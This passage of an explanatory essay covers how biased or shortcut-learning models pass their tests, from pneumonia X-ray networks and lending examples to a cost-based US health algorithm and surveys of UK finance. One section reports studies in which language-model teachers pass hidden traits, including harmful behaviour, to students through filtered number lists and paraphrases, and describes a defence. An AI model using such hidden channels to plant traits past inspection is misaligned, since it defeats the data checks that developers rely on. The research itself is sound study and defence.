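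To test whether networks exploited this, they built five training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. All five sets had the same overall rate of pneumonia and differed only in how the cases were split between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC at these two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
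| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly a patient's hospital predicted the disease, the better the network performed at the hospitals that supplied its training data, but this advantage disappeared in Indiana. This is the strongest evidence in the study because the researchers changed the suspected cause and saw the result change.

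The original drop from 0.931 to 0.815 mainly reflects an inflated score at the hospitals that supplied the training data, rather than harm from combining their data. Networks trained on only one hospital did no better in Indiana, where the NIH network scored 0.725 and the Mount Sinai network 0.756. The inflated score could still lead doctors elsewhere to trust the combined network too much. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 of the images there showed pneumonia. The two single-hospital networks did significantly worse at each other's hospitals, but their slightly lower results in Indiana could be due to chance.

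### Would an explanation have exposed the shortcut?

Rudin uses this study as a warning about black boxes. She writes that the network was picking up on the word "portable", which appears on images from mobile machines used at patients' bedsides. She argues that if the researchers had used an interpretable model, or even an explained one, "this issue would never have gone unnoticed".

The researchers noticed the fault, partly by using an explanation tool. In a blog post, *What are radiological deep learning models actually learning?*, Zech shows heat maps for a network trained on NIH images. In one, the network ranked a patient's risk of pneumonia above almost all others in the dataset, but the strongest evidence came from the lower edges of the image. It treated two of the most suspicious areas of the lung as evidence against pneumonia. In other images, it gave weight to the word PORTABLE.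 So Rudin is right that explaining a model can reveal this kind of fault.

At Mount Sinai, a neural network could distinguish emergency department X-rays from ward X-rays with 100 percent accuracy. The emergency department used a different make of scanner, and the hospital's archive stored that department's images with light and dark reversed and with distinctive text. Zech and colleagues found this out only by looking through the images. A heat map is of limited help when most of the image indicates which hospital it came from, since the map shows where the evidence is but not what it consists of.

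An interpretable model might have made the scanner's influence visible. In a points system with an input called "portable scanner", anyone could see how many points that input adds, much as doctors once spotted a strange rule about asthma in a readable model of pneumonia risk. But that input requires a record of the scanner type, which the NIH dataset does not include. A network that works from pixels has no such input to inspect, and Rudin accepts that interpretability is much harder to define for images.

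Researchers can test whether a model uses a suspected shortcut by editing the images. Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays* describes a team that swapped the text between X-rays of patients with and without COVID-19. This changed the models' performance, so the models had been relying on the text.

Testing the network at another hospital is a good check, but it can miss shortcuts that work everywhere. Doctors in every hospital order portable X-rays for very ill patients, so a network may treat a portable X-ray as a sign of illness. Zech and colleagues point out that patients with a collapsed lung often have a chest tube in place to treat it, so a network may learn to look for the tube. Such a network could score well at many hospitals and still miss collapsed lungs in new arrivals to the emergency department, who need the diagnosis most and do not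 have a tube yet.

### Data written by other models

Developers also train models on text written by other models. In distillation, a "student" model learns to imitate the outputs of a "teacher", often to get a cheaper version of it. If the teacher has an unwanted trait, a natural precaution is to remove every output that shows it.

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) found in *Subliminal Learning* that filtering training data may not be enough to keep a bias out of a model. They told a language model, the "teacher", that it loved owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They kept only the outputs that consisted of numbers in a strict format, then trained a fresh copy of the original model, the "student", on them. The student came to prefer owls. *Nature* published the work in April 2026. Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026) reports that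 in experiments with OpenAI's GPT-4.1, students named their teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60 percent of the time, compared with 12 percent for students whose teacher had no favourite.

The same thing happened when the researchers trained a teacher model to behave harmfully. They had it generate lists of numbers, then removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Student models trained on the remaining numbers still gave harmful answers. The team searched the data for signs of the traits by hand and with other language models, but neither method found them reliably.

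The effect depends on the teacher and student starting from the same base model. Numbers from a teacher based on GPT-4.1 nano affected students based on GPT-4.1 nano, but not students based on Qwen2.5, a model from another company. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o could influence each other, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same starting point.

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that helps explain this, and a simplified version of the argument is short. Let the base model have weights $\theta$ and let the teacher have weights $\theta + d$, where $d$ is a small change that includes whatever makes it love owls. For any given input, the teacher's output differs from the base model's by about $Jd$, where $J$ records how the output responds to each weight. The student starts at $\theta$, so this is also the gap it has to close. A small training step to reduce the squared gap changes the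 student's weights by $\eta J^{\top}Jd$, where $\eta$ is a small positive number. Comparing this step with the teacher's change gives

$$d \cdot (\eta J^{\top} J d) = \eta \lVert Jd \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The step therefore never points away from the teacher, whether the input is about owls, numbers or anything else. If the student starts from different weights, the gap also includes all the other differences between the two models, and the argument fails. Even when the models share a base, the argument shows only that the student's weights move in the teacher's direction. Experiments showed that the student also acquires the teacher's preference for owls.

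Ordinary sentences can also pass a trait from one model to another. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) had a teacher model that favoured dolphins paraphrase sentences unrelated to animals, and used a second model to discard paraphrases that changed the meaning. Student models trained on the remaining paraphrases were 19 percentage points more likely to name dolphins as their favourite animal than students of a neutral teacher. The effect was still 18 points when the original sentences insulted dolphins. For eagles, the corresponding increases were 11 and 13 points. Of the other three animals, two showed small effects and one showed no significant effect.

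*Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to prevent this kind of transfer without knowing the trait in advance, which earlier methods required. The researchers have the same teacher model write data for several unrelated tasks, train a separate copy of the base model on each dataset, and compare how the weights changed. The skills learned vary from task to task, but the trait should change the weights in much the same way each time.

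Suppose that across four datasets the change linked to arithmetic measures 6, 0, 3 and 7, and the change linked to owls measures 1.0, 1.1, 0.9 and 1.0. The arithmetic change has the larger average, 4 against 1, but its variance is 7.5, compared with 0.005 for the owl change. Dividing each average by its variance gives about 0.5 for arithmetic and 200 for owls, so the hidden owl trait stands out.

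In tests on Qwen2.5, subtracting the change found in this way removed the preference without harming performance on the tasks. Exaggerating the change made the model mention the animal when asked unrelated questions, such as one about the capital of France, so an investigator could identify the trait. Egan and colleagues tested only favourite animals, and the method might miss a trait that appears only in certain situations. It also requires access to the model's weights and several datasets from the same teacher. None of these experiments tested whether a model can pass on a bias against a group of people in this way.

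## Why a biased model can pass its tests

A bank can check whether its model has merely memorised its training examples by testing it on old loans it set aside before training. But this test can't reveal whether the model has learned the faults in the bank's records, because the loans set aside have the same faults. *Whence Is A Model Fair?* (2025) makes this point about the usual practice of splitting data at random, which gives the test set much the same bias as the training set.

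Suppose 800 people from group A and 200 from group B apply for loans, and half of each group would repay. The bank's officers approve all 400 applicants in group A who would repay. In group B they also require ten years with the same employer, so they approve only 50 of the 100 who would repay. They refuse everyone else. The bank then trains a model on these decisions. Because the files contain everything the officers looked at, the model learns to copy the decisions exactly.

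| | Group A | Group B | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Would repay | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Approved by the model | 400 | 50 | 450 |
| Accuracy against the officers' decisions | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy against true repayment | 100% | 75% | 95% |
| Good applicants refused | 0% | 50% | 10% |

The bank can't calculate the last two rows, because it doesn't know which refused applicants would have repaid. Checking each group separately doesn't help either, since the model matches the officers perfectly in both. *Fairness On The Ground* (2021) notes that popular fairness measures, such as equal false positive rates, assume that the test labels are true. Papers on these measures often acknowledge that the labels might be biased, but they rarely measure the bias.

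This model would also score higher on the test than a better one. A model that approved all 500 good applicants would disagree with the officers about 50 people, so it would score 95 percent overall and 75 percent in group B. Researchers often find that making a model fairer makes it less accurate. In *ABCFair*, Defrance, Buyl and De Bie (2024) consider this unsurprising when the labels used to measure accuracy are themselves biased. They use a dataset of 856 students with two sets of labels: people's guesses about how each student would do at school, and the students' actual results. Developers can train a model on the guesses and test it on the results. Datasets with both kinds of label are rare and often small.

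The bank would not discover the bias by monitoring the loans, because all 450 borrowers repay. The only visible sign is that the model approves 50 percent of group A and 25 percent of group B. But the bank's files would look the same if only 50 people in group B had been creditworthy, so its managers can mistake the gap for a real difference in creditworthiness. At a real bank, some borrowers would default, and an unusually low default rate in group B might suggest that the officers had been stricter with that group.

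### Repayment is known only for approved loans

The bank could train its model on repayment instead of its officers' decisions, but it knows only whether the 450 people it approved repaid. Researchers call such outcomes selective labels, because an earlier decision determined who has one. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) uses bail as its main example. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail, nobody finds out whether that person would have come back for trial.

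The test data has no labels for the 550 refused applicants. If none of them would have repaid, all 1,000 of the model's decisions were correct, but if all of them would have, only 450 were. The records alone are therefore compatible with any accuracy from 45 to 100 percent. The range is 50 to 100 percent for group A and 25 to 100 percent for group B. The bank knows less about group B because its officers refused a larger share of that group. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) studies what can still be learned about accuracy and fairness when test data is missing labels in this way.

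A lender can narrow the range by making assumptions. For instance, it can give extra weight to approved borrowers who resemble the refused applicants. But nobody in group B with less than ten years in a job ever got a loan, so the bank would have to assume that such applicants behave like similar people in group A. That assumption is true in this example, but the bank could not check it.

*Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) notes that staff sometimes overrule a model because of information it doesn't have, such as a County Court Judgment (a British court order over a debt), so approved and refused applicants with identical files may differ in risk. The paper also explains that tests on approved borrowers make a model look better than it is, because earlier models had already picked out these borrowers as the least risky.

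The researchers could check their methods properly because they had data from a lender that had approved some loans at random. Their results suggest that guessing the missing labels of refused applicants improves a model only modestly. Better estimates of how a model performs on all applicants were more useful, and raised profit by about 8 percent when they used them to decide how many applicants to accept.

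A lender may also take agreement with its past refusals as proof that a model works. *AI-BAAM* (2025) describes a credit score for small businesses in Malaysia. Its developers built the score using data from approved applicants, then applied it to 264 rejected ones. The score rated 256 as high risk, 8 as medium risk and none as low risk, and the developers concluded that it works consistently for rejected applicants too. This is some evidence that the rejected businesses resembled risky borrowers, but nobody knows whether any of them would have repaid. The model in the invented example would agree with all 550 of the officers' refusals, including the 50 mistaken ones.

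### When the test labels are wrong

Even when everyone in a dataset has a label, the labels may be wrong more often for one group than for another. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova, 2020) shows that when arrests are used as a measure of crime, a model that looks fair in predicting arrests can still predict crime unfairly.

A 2016 ProPublica investigation of COMPAS found that Black defendants had a higher false positive rate and a lower false negative rate than White defendants. One common response was that these gaps merely reflect a higher rate of rearrest among Black defendants. Fogliato and colleagues reanalysed ProPublica's data to ask what would follow if some White defendants had reoffended without being caught. To keep the analysis simple, they assumed that there were no false arrests and the records of Black defendants were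 accurate.

In the records, White defendants had a false positive rate of 23 percent and a false negative rate of 48 percent. The uncaught reoffenders count as people who stayed out of trouble, and correcting this changes both rates:

- If more than 48 percent of them had low scores, the true false negative rate is higher than 48 percent.
- If more than 23 percent of them had high scores, the true false positive rate is lower than 23 percent.

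Each person whose offence went uncaught had either a low score or a high one, and either case would widen a gap between the races. If counting uncaught offences made the true reoffending rates equal, the disparities would be larger than the recorded ones for most ways those offences could be spread across the scores.

How much unequal policing affects arrests depends on the crime. The limited evidence suggests that it is not a major factor in arrests for violence. But surveys suggest that White people are at least as likely as Black people to use or sell drugs, yet Black people are more than twice as likely to be arrested for it.

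Medical images allow a more direct check, because experts can draw a second, better set of labels. Parikh, Das and Feragen (2025), in *Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation*, tested a model that outlines breast tumours on scans and does worse for younger women. On a scale from 0 to 1, the gap between the best and worst age groups was 0.040 when they compared the model's outlines with expert radiologists' outlines, and 0.056, or 40 percent larger, when they used outlines drawn by another program.

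Faulty labels can also make a gap between groups look smaller. In *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*, Parikh, Frank and colleagues (2026) trained models to outline faces in photographs, after shrinking the labeled outlines for some of the women. When they raised the share of women with shrunken outlines from 50 to 75 percent, the gap between men and women measured against the faulty labels fell from 11.4 to 10.0 points. The true gap grew from 5.5 to 17.0 points, but a developer with only the faulty labels would have thought the model was getting fairer.

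Test labels that resemble the model's own outputs can also inflate its score and make trivial differences between groups statistically significant. In *False Confidence* (Juni, Feragen and Parikh, 2026), a model that outlines bones in the neck scored about 8 points higher on a 100-point scale against another model's labels than against expert ones. With the expert labels, none of 63 tests for differences between groups gave a significant result. With the machine labels, 11 did, including one for a difference by age too small to matter to patients. That difference stood out because the machine labels had less random variation.

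Independent labels for the test set are therefore worth paying for. Software extracted the labels for the NIH chest X-rays from radiologists' reports and made mistakes. According to *Artificial intelligence for chest radiography* (Matsuo, Nishio and colleagues, 2026), software also labelled the training data in Stanford University's CheXpert dataset, but radiologists labelled its 500 test studies by hand. Labelling by hand can reveal the software's mistakes, but not illness in people who were never sent for an X-ray.

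Collecting more records of the same kind may not help. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) describes experiments in which researchers changed some positive labels to negative for a disadvantaged group in the training data. This harmed fairness considerably more than having too few members of the group. Even when fairly few labels were wrong, it could be better to leave the group out of training. The researchers changed only the training labels, so they could measure the harm on a test set without these errors.

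### An algorithm that predicted cost instead of illness

An algorithm that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care would have passed a reasonable test for racial bias. It predicted patients' costs to select them for programmes that provide dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Industry estimates suggest that tools of this type score about 200 million Americans a year.

For *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues had the algorithm's inputs and scores, knew the label it was trained to predict, and could link the scores to medical records from a large academic hospital. Their main sample was 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015.

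The algorithm was trained to predict a patient's total medical cost in the following year. It used a year of insurance claims data, including diagnoses, medications and costs, but not race. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if they scored above the 97th percentile. It asked doctors to consider enrolling patients who scored above the 55th percentile.

The researchers first compared the scores with patients' actual costs the next year. Black and White patients with the same score had roughly the same costs. At the median score, Black patients cost \$5,147 and White patients \$4,995. In the top 5 percent of scores, they cost \$35,541 and \$34,059. By this measure, the algorithm was not biased against Black patients.

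The researchers then compared the scores with patients' health. At the cutoff for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Laboratory results and blood pressure readings also showed that, at the same score, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia, as well as higher cholesterol. These measurements are a useful check because a count of diagnoses misses conditions that doctors have not found.

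Both results are possible because less money is spent on Black patients than on equally ill White patients, so an accurate prediction of cost understates how ill Black patients are. With the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost \$1,801 less a year on average. Their costs were lower for specialists and inpatient surgery but higher for emergency visits and dialysis. All the patients had insurance, so the researchers suggest other causes, such as difficulty getting to appointments, distrust of the health system and doctors' own biases.

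To estimate the effect, the researchers simulated a fairer selection. They replaced the healthiest White patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of the automatically selected group rose from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. The study's abstract describes these figures as the percentage of Black patients who receive extra help. That wording is easy to misread, because the figures are the percentage of selected patients who are Black.

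The researchers also trained three new models that differed only in the label they predicted, and looked at the 3 percent of patients each model scored highest.

| Label | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% | Black share of the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
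| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

A developer who judged the models by how well they found expensive patients would choose the first, which selects the fewest Black patients. The Society of Actuaries had evaluated the ten most widely used algorithms, including this one, by how well they predicted cost.

Doctors did little to correct the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 percent were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have made the share 18.3 percent, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Choosing the ones among them with the worst predicted health would have made it 26.9 percent.

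The researchers contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on its own national data of 3,695,943 patients. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. The researchers and the company then tried a label that combined cost with health, which cut the excess by 84 percent, to 7,758. They planned to build better health measures into a later version.

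The study did not name the algorithm, but New York's regulators identified it as Impact Pro, sold by UnitedHealth Group's subsidiary Optum, in a letter to the group's head on 25 October 2019. Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019) reports that they told the company to either show that the product did not discriminate or stop using it. According to Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias*, the regulators called the results unlawful in New York whether or not anyone intended them. UnitedHealth replied that the researchers had confirmed its cost model was "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do". That was true, but hospitals were using predicted cost to decide who needed care.

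Obermeyer told Scientific American, for *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, that developers should audit such products before they affect patients. Testing at other hospitals exposed the pneumonia network's shortcut, but it would not have been enough for this algorithm, because the manufacturer's national data contained the same gap between cost and illness as the hospital's records.

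### Higher accuracy for Black patients

Developers often look for bias by checking whether a model is less accurate for a minority. This check would have missed the case described in *Paradoxical inflation of prediction model performance measures in minority patient subgroups* (Ladhania, Ho and colleagues, 2026), in which a model predicted which patients would still be filling opioid prescriptions months after surgery. Its AUC was 0.93 for Black patients and 0.86 for White patients, even though Black patients made up less than 5 percent of the 24,040 people in the data. A second model also had a higher AUC for Black patients, 0.71 against 0.59, but that difference could have been due to chance.

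AUC depends on the patients as well as the model. Take two invented groups of 100 patients and a model that knows everyone's exact risk. In the first group, half the patients have a 10 percent risk and half have a 50 percent risk. In the second, the risks are 20 and 40 percent. About 30 patients in each group will have the bad outcome, which makes 30 × 70 = 2,100 pairs of one patient with it and one without. Counting a tied pair as half right gives

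$$\text{first group: } \frac{25 \times 45 + \tfrac{1}{2}(25 \times 25 + 5 \times 45)}{2{,}100} \approx 0.74$$

$$\text{second group: } \frac{20 \times 40 + \tfrac{1}{2}(20 \times 30 + 10 \times 40)}{2{,}100} \approx 0.62$$

The model is equally good in both groups, but the first is easier to rank because its patients differ more.

The Black patients in the opioid study also varied more in their predicted risk. To see whether this explained the gap, the researchers matched each Black patient in the test set with one or two similar White patients. The AUC for these White patients was 0.88 or 0.89, and the difference from Black patients was no longer statistically significant.

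Ladhania and colleagues suggest that "upstream bias", meaning disadvantages that affect the data before anyone trains a model, may have made the model look better for Black patients. For example, if unequal care leaves some members of a group much sicker than others, their risks become easier to rank. They say their results are consistent with this explanation but do not prove it, because they could not rule out faulty labels or unmeasured differences between the groups. More than half of the original gap also remained after matching, and it may have lost statistical significance partly because the comparison included fewer White patients.

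The label is particularly suspect because it is based on filled prescriptions, and earlier research found that Black patients have worse access to opioids. A patient who could not get a prescription would count as someone who had stopped using the drug. Despite the higher AUC, the model at a fixed threshold wrongly flagged a larger share of the Black patients who did not go on to long-term use.

### Small groups and missing group data

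Even with correct labels, a model can be accurate on average but much less accurate for one group. In the lending example, accuracy against true repayment would be 95 percent overall but only 75 percent in group B. Errors on a group as small as the bank's seasonal workers would barely change the overall figure.

Reporting a group's error rate separately helps only if the test set includes enough of its members. Suppose the test set includes 20 seasonal workers and the model makes 3 errors on them. The measured error rate is 15 percent, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 3 to 38 percent. With 150 errors in 1,000 cases, the measured rate is also 15 percent, but the plausible range is about 13 to 17 percent.

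Checking one attribute at a time can also miss a problem. Take four groups of equal size:

| Error rate | Women | Men | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black applicants | 20% | 10% | 15% |
| White applicants | 10% | 20% | 15% |
| Average | 15% | 15% | 15% |

A bank that compared Black with White applicants, and then women with men, would find no difference. Testing every combination of race and gender would reveal the pattern, but Defrance and colleagues note that each further division leaves fewer people in each group, which makes real differences harder to detect.

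Many developers do not check whether a model's errors differ between groups. *Humanizing pulmonary care in the era of acoustic artificial intelligence* (Irfan, Muhammad-Kamal and colleagues, 2025) cites a review of research on AI and disability, which found that none of 34 modelling studies had done so. Other developers lack the data to check. A bank that deletes ethnicity from its files to prevent discrimination cannot compare its error rates by ethnicity. Obermeyer and colleagues could detect the health algorithm's bias because the hospital had recorded how patients described their race, which the algorithm did not use.

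### Decisions that become training data

The bank retrains its model on the loans that the old model approved, so some mistakes become permanent. Suppose the model puts the default risk of seasonal workers at 20 percent when it is really 10. The bank refuses applicants whose estimated risk is above about 14 percent, so it refuses them all. A year later it has no new repayment records for seasonal workers and no reason to change the estimate.

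If a model estimates a group of applicants' risk of default at 10 percent when it is really 20, the bank will lend to them, see the extra defaults and correct the model. If the model instead overestimates their risk, the bank may reject them and never find out how many would have repaid. The bank therefore corrects mistakes in applicants' favour more readily than mistakes against them.

The bank could find out by lending to some seasonal workers anyway. At the earlier profit of $1-7p$ units per loan, 100 trial loans would lose about 40 units if the risk were 20 percent and earn about 30 if it were 10 percent. The bank would also gain the records it needs to correct the model. Kozodoi and colleagues had such records from randomly approved loans, but very few earlier studies did.

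A cheaper option is to use the current model to predict how refused applicants would have behaved and add those predictions to the training data. Kozodoi and colleagues warn that this can spread the model's errors. Here the new model would learn from the old one's predictions that seasonal workers are risky, though nobody had lent to them. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) argues mathematically that simple ways of handling the missing labels do not guarantee fairness when decisions affect later applicants. It proposes a method that accounts for the model's confidence in its predictions. In partly simulated tests, this did about as well as a method given all the true outcomes.

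Health programmes could create a similar loop. Obermeyer and colleagues note that the programmes for high-risk patients increase some costs, such as primary care and help at home. Past costs are among the algorithm's inputs, so a patient who gets into the programme may receive a higher score the next year than an equally ill patient who was left out.

In the study of breast scans, Parikh and colleagues measured the effect of one round of feedback by training a new model on outlines drawn by an existing program instead of by experts. The true gap between age groups grew from 0.040 to 0.066, an increase of 66 percent.

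## Why organisations that use a model may not notice

When a biased model passes its tests, staff or customers might still notice a problem. A loan officer could wonder why so many sound applications are rejected, or a refused customer could complain. It's hard to say how often this happens, since researchers rarely get to watch a bank using its models. Most of the evidence from finance comes from people in the industry describing their own firms.

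### Interviews in German finance

Kruse and colleagues interviewed their 22 experts in and around the German financial industry for roughly half an hour each. Some worked at banks and insurers, mostly as leaders of AI projects. Others worked at SAP, Microsoft, IBM and Salesforce, where they advised customers on AI products, or were consultants at PwC. The researchers sorted the answers under three headings from an older theory of how firms adopt new technology: the technology itself, the organisation, and its environment.

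Two-thirds of the experts named the availability and quality of training data as a technological obstacle. Kruse and colleagues describe this mainly as a worry about whether AI would work. A firm needed digital records rich enough to yield useful conclusions. A complete and tidy archive of prejudiced loan decisions would count as good data by that standard.

The experts also reported that people's wariness of the AI "black box" slowed adoption. A system that learns changes its behaviour over time, so its outputs may come to conflict with a firm's ethical standards. Kruse and colleagues advised firms to make their systems explainable, to adapt their risk management to AI, and to take particular care with systems that deal directly with customers.

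The main organisational problem was a shortage of skills. Many of the experts liked the idea of an "AI trainer", an employee who would keep improving a system while it was in use. This person would be well placed to spot bias, provided they looked beyond the firm's own records.

The environmental findings concern pressure from outside the firm. New financial technology companies were pushing banks to adopt AI. Regulation and customers' moral concerns and fear of losing control over data held banks back, though some interviewees implied that regulation also gave firms a "welcome excuse" not to change. The researchers wanted politicians to set ethical standards for AI, for instance in a code of conduct.

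The study is only weak evidence that biased decisions go undetected, because it records experts' concerns. Kruse and colleagues did not examine a model, count any decisions or compare outcomes for different groups of customers. Financial firms were using few AI applications at the time, so much of what the experts described was a risk they foresaw. Some of the experts also worked for companies that sold AI or advised on it, which may have influenced their view of the obstacles.

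The finding about distrust even suggests the opposite, because a bank that doesn't use a model makes no biased decisions with it. The interviews do show that in 2019 people close to the work thought firms might not understand their models' outputs and would need new controls.

### Later interviews

Some banks were still holding models back several years later. For *Beyond the black box*, Solaimani and Long (2025) interviewed 16 people in four countries: seven from business, six academics and three engineers. One interviewee, who worked in personal banking, said their organisation had models but did not yet let the outputs affect customers, because "they cannot be certain the output is not biased".

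That bank knew which models it had. At some other organisations, according to a consultant, "employees do not even know what they have in AI and analytics", so they can't check all their models for bias.

Other firms were further along in explaining their models. An engineer described a commercial bank that tells both the customer and the staff handling the application how the model reached its output, including when it refuses a loan. One academic mentioned a bank that had wrongly denied loans because its credit risk models were biased. This is the closest thing to a real case in these interviews, but the paper doesn't name the bank or give any figures. Solaimani and Long were collecting opinions on a framework for making AI explainable, not measuring how common such failures are.

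For *Scratching the Surface of Responsible AI in Financial Services*, Skouloudis and Venkatraman (2025) asked 15 professionals at European financial institutions what stopped them from putting responsible AI principles into practice. They identified nine non-technical barriers, including unclear roles, old processes and tight budgets. The interviewees also considered the risks of generative AI, which produces text and images, more urgent than those of earlier kinds of AI. If that is typical, a credit model that has been in use for years may get less scrutiny than a new chatbot, even though the credit model affects people's lives more.

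Everyone in this sample had a key role in making their organisation's AI responsible. Organisations without such a person are probably no better at noticing bias, and may well be worse.

### Models that firms buy

In *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey of 118 firms by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, 34 percent of the firms using or planning to use AI said they completely understood the AI they had, and 46 percent said they understood it only partly. The main reason for partial understanding was that firms had bought some of their AI from other companies.

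The regulators published a fourth survey, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), on 26 October. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 196 firms responded, 105 of which completed the full questionnaire. This time the regulators asked separately about systems that firms had developed themselves and systems from outside suppliers. *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026) reports that 77 percent of respondents reported deep knowledge of their own systems, against 24 percent for suppliers' systems. For suppliers' systems, 81 percent relied on the supplier's assurances and on contracts.

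Outside suppliers provided 53 percent of the systems that firms rated as highly material (important to the business or to many customers), up from 35 percent in 2024. The two samples of firms differ, which may explain part of the rise.

Supervising these systems is difficult even for firms that try. Of the respondents, 54 percent had trouble applying their usual rules for managing model risk to suppliers' models. The FCA heard something similar from about 140 firms it dealt with during 2025. The regulator called it a "challenge" for firms to assess whether a supplier's AI activities fit their own risk frameworks (MLex, 2026). Suppliers don't always know what a regulated customer needs, either. Participants at roundtables summarised by the Bank of England (2026) said this slowed contract negotiations, and several suggested that the Bank help the two sides agree on minimum standards.

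All these figures are firms' own assessments, and a firm that reports deep knowledge of a model might still not know whether it is biased. The 2024 survey gives a better idea of what firms check. In it, 88 percent of firms using AI said they monitored their models' effectiveness with accuracy and related measures. The invented bank's model, which copied its officers' prejudice, would have scored perfectly on these measures. On data ethics, bias and fairness, 34 percent of respondents had practices specific to AI, another 40 percent relied on general ones, and about a quarter reported neither.

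Firms with AI policies also don't always follow them up. In the 2026 survey, 94 percent of the firms that completed the full questionnaire had firm-wide AI policies, principles or standards, but only about half reported ongoing monitoring of their systems, and about half reported periodic reviews. Regulators may force firms to do more. Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* reports that the FCA has found failings in how more than 200 financial companies use AI, and that lawyers expect it to act.

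### Who pays for a wrong refusal

A firm is more likely to find an error that costs it money. HSBC uses AI to check about 1.35 billion transactions a month for signs of financial crime. When the system wrongly flags a transaction, an investigator has to review it, so the bank pays for every false alarm and has a record of it. Skouloudis and Venkatraman report that HSBC says the AI has cut false alarms by 60 percent.

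Wrongly refusing a loan also costs the bank the profit it would have made, but nobody at the bank sees that loss because, with selective labels, the bank never learns that the applicant would have repaid. A default, by contrast, comes with a name, a date and an amount, and somebody has to write a report on it.

The company that supplied the score loses even less. If it charges the bank for each application it scores, it earns the same fee for a wrong refusal as for a right one. Rudin makes the broader point that companies selling black-box models profit from them but do not necessarily answer for individual predictions. Errors could damage the supplier's reputation and lead the bank to take its business elsewhere, but only if the bank discovers them.

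Competition can help, because a bank can make money by lending to reliable seasonal workers whom a rival turns away, but this works best when the two banks' models make different mistakes. Lenders that share a supplier may wrongly refuse the same applicants. In the 2024 survey, the three most frequently named model suppliers accounted for 44 percent of all those that firms named, up from 18 percent in 2022, though these figures cover every kind of AI, not just credit scoring.

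Even when someone suspects an error, it may be unclear who should investigate. In the same survey, 72 percent of firms held their executives accountable for AI and its outputs, 64 percent named developers and data scientists, and 57 percent named the business staff who used it. Most firms named three or more responsible people or bodies. Suppose the supplier built the score, a risk committee chose the threshold, and a loan officer signed the refusal. The officer could truthfully say that the score was too high, the committee that it relied on the supplier's figures, and the supplier that it never refused anybody.

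### One applicant sees one decision

The woman whose score was 0.18 knows that the bank refused her, but not what it told other people with the same income and debts, so she can't tell whether it treated her differently. Loan applicants rarely meet each other. Glenn Rodríguez found out how one answer affected his COMPAS score only because he was in prison with other people who had scores and were willing to show him their forms.

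Married couples, unlike most applicants, can easily compare the credit limits they are given. In November 2019 the software developer David Heinemeier Hansson complained on Twitter that the Apple Card had given him a credit limit 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns and had been married for years. Other couples reported similar gaps, and New York's Department of Financial Services investigated Goldman Sachs, the bank that issued the card. After examining data on nearly 400,000 applicants from the state, the department reported in March 2021 that it had found no unlawful discrimination against women, but it criticised the bank's customer service and lack of transparency.

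The complaint led somebody with access to the data to examine it, but the couples' own comparisons could not settle the question. Two spouses can differ in many ways that matter to a lender, such as which of them holds the older accounts.

Refused applicants would need a lot of cases to detect bias on their own. Suppose a bank refuses 40 percent of applicants from one group and 30 percent of equally creditworthy applicants from another. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting this gap with the usual statistical test, an investigator would need about this many people from each group:

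$$n \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2 \times (0.4 \times 0.6 + 0.3 \times 0.7)}{(0.4-0.3)^2} \approx 353$$

The constant 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5 percent, and 0.84 corresponds to the 80 percent chance of success. The investigator therefore needs about 700 people, including those who got their loans and have no reason to complain, as well as enough of their financial details to be sure the two groups are comparable. The bank already has most of this on file, whereas an applicant has only one letter.

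### Reviewers who follow the model

Many organisations have an employee check a model's recommendation before it takes effect. This should catch some errors, but people tend to follow automated advice, a habit known as automation bias. In the study of the American health algorithm, doctors could choose which of the flagged patients to enrol, but their choices barely changed the proportion of Black patients.

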